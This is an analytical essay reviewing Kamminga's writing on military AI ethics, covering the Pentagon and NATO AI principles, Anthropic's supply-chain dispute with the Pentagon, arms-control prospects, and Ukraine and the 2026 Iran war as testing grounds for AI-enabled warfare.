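In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *Taming the Killer Robot* describes these principles as self-regulation. "Equitable" means keeping unintended bias low, "traceable" means that people can audit the data and the design, and "governable" means, among other things, that they can switch the system off. NATO adopted similar principles in October 2021, and Britain in June 2022. Kamminga pointed out that such principles came with no authority to enforce them, and he saw four roles they might play.

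They might be a stopgap until parliaments pass proper laws. He thought laws could ease part of the conflict between speed and care, but he saw no political or bureaucratic will to write them.

They might also remain a substitute for law, or even become an argument against having any. Critics call this "ethics-washing". Kamminga was more hopeful, because he thought a public promise arguably forces the Pentagon to report on its progress and answer for any gap between its words and its practice. That accountability depends on outsiders being able to see the practice, but later in the same article he complained that work on defence AI ethics was inward-looking and opaque, and that governments always know more than parliaments, and parliaments more than citizens.

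Kamminga also missed some of what the Pentagon had said about implementing its principles. He wrote that there had been no public statements on this apart from guidelines published in November 2021 by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms. But Stanley-Lockman had already reported in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* that a strategy and "implementation pathway" were on the way, and the Pentagon released them in June 2022, three months before Kamminga's article. Their release doesn't show that the Pentagon was following its principles.

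A third possibility was that the principles would make the Pentagon stricter with its suppliers. Companies would have to show that their products were trustworthy and explainable, which would create business for firms such as CalypsoAI and Fiddler AI. Explainable AI methods show how a system reached its output, for example by highlighting the part of an image that led a program to label a vehicle as a tank. Kamminga doubted that governments could make explainability a legal requirement while researchers were still working out what it meant. He added that explainability alone might never make a system ethical, because battlefields are so unpredictable. This seems right, since an officer can understand why a program recommended a building and still not know that a family moved in last week.

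In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, pressed the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The month before, a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

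*How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep, predicts similar clashes elsewhere, because the people deploying AI treat accountability as an obstacle to operations. Kamminga had imagined a strict customer and lax suppliers, and didn't consider what would happen if the supplier wanted tighter limits than the customer.

The last role he saw for NATO was as a model for other states. Countries that buy AI systems from NATO members might have to take ethics seriously even if they didn't care about it, because the seller's principles would come with the product. That might work on a small country buying drones, but it gives NATO very little influence over China or Russia, rivals that can build their own systems and whose progress makes everyone else hurry.

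### Who makes the "human choice"?

Kamminga proposed more money for responsible AI, more research into turning principles into practice, and more sharing of the results among allies and with countries outside NATO. He thought tools for checking AI systems could do more for ethics if they became mandatory. He also wanted governments to treat ethics as part of their soft power, their ability to attract other countries rather than coerce them.

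Some of this has since happened. In September 2025 an international commission chaired by Byung-se Yun of South Korea published guidance on military AI. Its commissioners include the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng and the Dutch ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven (GC REAIM, 2025), so its membership extends well beyond NATO. The guidance offers practical recommendations, according to HCSS's *Responsible Bytes podcast GC REAIM Strategic Guidance with Sofia Romansky*, but a commission of experts can't make a defence ministry follow them.

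Kamminga didn't expect his own proposals to be enough either. He wrote that conflicting geopolitical and military interests would keep preventing governments from dealing with AI ethics, and that neither laws nor technical fixes would solve this. He thought the only hope was human beings, who would have to decide where to draw the line.

This is the weakest step in the article, because the people who would draw the line are the same ministers, generals and voters who fear losing to China. Two rival states might both prefer that neither let software choose targets. Each may still be better off going ahead, whatever the other does, because holding back alone means facing a faster enemy. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. One side's sincere moral choice doesn't resolve it, but an agreement that each side can check might. The cep paper makes the same point about human control over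 weapons, arguing that unless other states make verifiable commitments, limits on one side mostly just put that side at a disadvantage.

Yet Kamminga had little faith in agreements. He noted that around 30 countries wanted a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but that no credible text was in sight and the biggest military powers preferred guidelines, more research or no change. Support for a treaty looked broader by 2024, when Austria brought together representatives of more than 140 countries to discuss regulating these weapons. The preferred phrase there was "meaningful human control", according to *Magnifying human confusion*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Kamminga had identified that idea as common ground two years earlier. Agreeing on a phrase is much easier than checking compliance, though. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could remove a drone's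 need for human permission to fire.

His argument has some historical support. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty obliged him to, and an international ban followed in 1972. So a government can choose restraint first and negotiate afterwards. But American officials doubted that the weapons were much use in war, so giving them up was a small sacrifice. The Soviet Union signed the ban, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its own programme.

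If governments won't choose restraint, companies might, as Anthropic tried to. But companies are unelected, and Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* that governments' growing reliance on defence firms is already eroding accountability. Commanders in the field could also exercise restraint. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, stresses their judgement and shares Kamminga's view that ethics is more than technical compliance. Commanders can refuse a strike, but they usually have little say in how the system was designed.

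Kamminga himself raised the hardest objection, asking what moral high ground is worth "if Russian tanks are at your doorstep". He answered that ethics has a value of its own, which should not depend on what China or Russia might do, and that governments need a convincing way to explain this to the public. He conceded that moral high ground doesn't win wars but recommended it as an asset in the wider competition between states. This ties the value of ethics back to rivalry with other states, a link he had just rejected.

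His answer isn't enough for a country under attack. The Dutch state secretary for defence, Boswijk (2026), in *Toespraak staatssecretaris Boswijk bij International Catholic Legislators Network te Rome*, said that AI lets a smaller democracy defend itself against a much larger autocracy, and called Ukraine's military innovation lifesaving. DKI APCSS argues that restraint can be unethical when it leads to foreseeable, avoidable harm. Kamminga could accept both points, since he asked for care in using AI and did not ask armies to do without it. But to answer them properly, he would have had to say which uses he would give up even if that put an army at a disadvantage. He named none, and a specific answer on this point would also have been the most awkward for RAIN.

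He ended with an image from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who had compared ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane. Kamminga replaced the aeroplane with a hypersonic missile, and wrote that AI ethics would stay that weak as long as countries thought only about competing militarily. His version changes the meaning slightly because a missile, unlike an aeroplane, has no brakes, so the useful decisions come before anyone builds or launches it.

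### Ukraine as a laboratory

Kamminga wrote his second article, on the war in Ukraine, with Robin Fontes, a retired US Army major general who had been deputy commander for operations at Army Cyber Command. The 2024 date in some references is almost certainly a mistake, because OODA Loop's *Ukraine is a Master Class in Cyber Defense* reproduced most of the article little more than a year after the Russian invasion.

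In *Ukraine a Living Lab for AI Warfare*, Fontes and Kamminga (2023) argued that a drone war isn't necessarily an AI war, in reply to journalists who had been calling Ukraine the first full-scale drone war. A pilot can steer a small drone into a tank by radio with hardly any AI. AI is involved when software recognises the tank, or guides the drone over the last stretch after jamming has cut the radio link. The number of drones at the front is therefore a poor measure of how many decisions are left to software. They concluded that AI had not yet changed the character of war, but that Ukraine was a laboratory for the next kind of war.

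The authors then blurred their own distinction. They listed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to hit, among the clear uses of AI. But their examples included commercial DJI Mavics, whose pilots mostly decide where to fly and what to film. They also mentioned the drone attack on the Russian warship *Admiral Makarov* in October 2022, without showing that AI had much to do with it.

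They were more convincing about intelligence work, where they thought Ukraine used AI most. Neural networks combined satellite images with drone video and photos from the ground, and could work out where somebody had taken a picture posted on social media. The American company Palantir supplied software for following troop movements and assessing damage. Ukraine's defence ministry began using Clearview AI's facial recognition in March 2022 to identify dead soldiers and Russian attackers. Primer analysed unencrypted Russian radio traffic and kept retraining its tools to recognise soldiers' slang for weapons. AI also helped Ukraine defend its computer networks, and propagandists used it to invent faces for fake social media accounts.

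The Primer example shows why Fontes and Kamminga thought a long war would improve these systems. Unlike an artillery shell, a program that recognises vehicles can get better with use, if somebody collects and labels the footage, retrains the program and sends the new version to the front.

Ukraine has since done this on a large scale. The non-profit OCHI has gathered 2 million hours of footage from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. Autonomy Global's *Ukraine War Becomes Live Test Bed for AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons* describes "Test in Ukraine", a scheme the government launched in July 2025. Foreign manufacturers train Ukrainian units remotely, the units use the weapons in combat, and the manufacturers receive detailed performance data.

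War Room also reports that AI has raised the accuracy of strikes by small piloted drones from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. This compares drones with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much the extra footage contributed. More data won't always help, because Russian troops change their camouflage and jamming, and a program trained on last year's vehicles may fail to recognise current ones.

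Whether Ukraine has become an AI war depends on the definition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as still an aspiration, with humans critical in decisions to attack. By that standard, "not yet" has held up well. Vo Quang (2025), writing in Spanish, treats Ukraine and Gaza as the first "AI wars" and cites the military analyst Peter Singer's comparison with Spain in 1936, where armies still dug trenches while tanks, radios and aircraft were starting to change war. This comparison is close to what Fontes and Kamminga meant by a laboratory.

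Their best forecast was that most military AI would work far from the battlefield, in planning, logistics and data analysis. In 2025 the legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey warned of a "silent revolution" in software that helps officers make decisions (Asser Institute, *Scholars warn for silent revolution in warfare driven by AI-powered decision systems*, 2025).

Palantir's Maven system, which is software of this kind, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 war on Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is about one every minute and a half, but many people were working at once, so the time spent on each target can't be worked out from this rate. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance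 on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the press reports are right, Minab is an example of the lack of care that Kamminga warned about in 2022.

Fontes and Kamminga ended their article on what they called a "tragic paradox". They wrote that AI systems learn from real combat every day that people die in Ukraine, and that the purpose is to fight the next war better rather than to end this one. The claim about purpose goes too far, because earlier in the article they said that companies were improving these systems "for immediate deployment", and a Ukrainian unit with more accurate drones may lose fewer soldiers this month.

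But they were right that the training will outlast the war. A manufacturer that tests a drone at the front can use what it learns to build weapons for other governments, and the Ukrainians who supplied the data may have no say in where those weapons are used.
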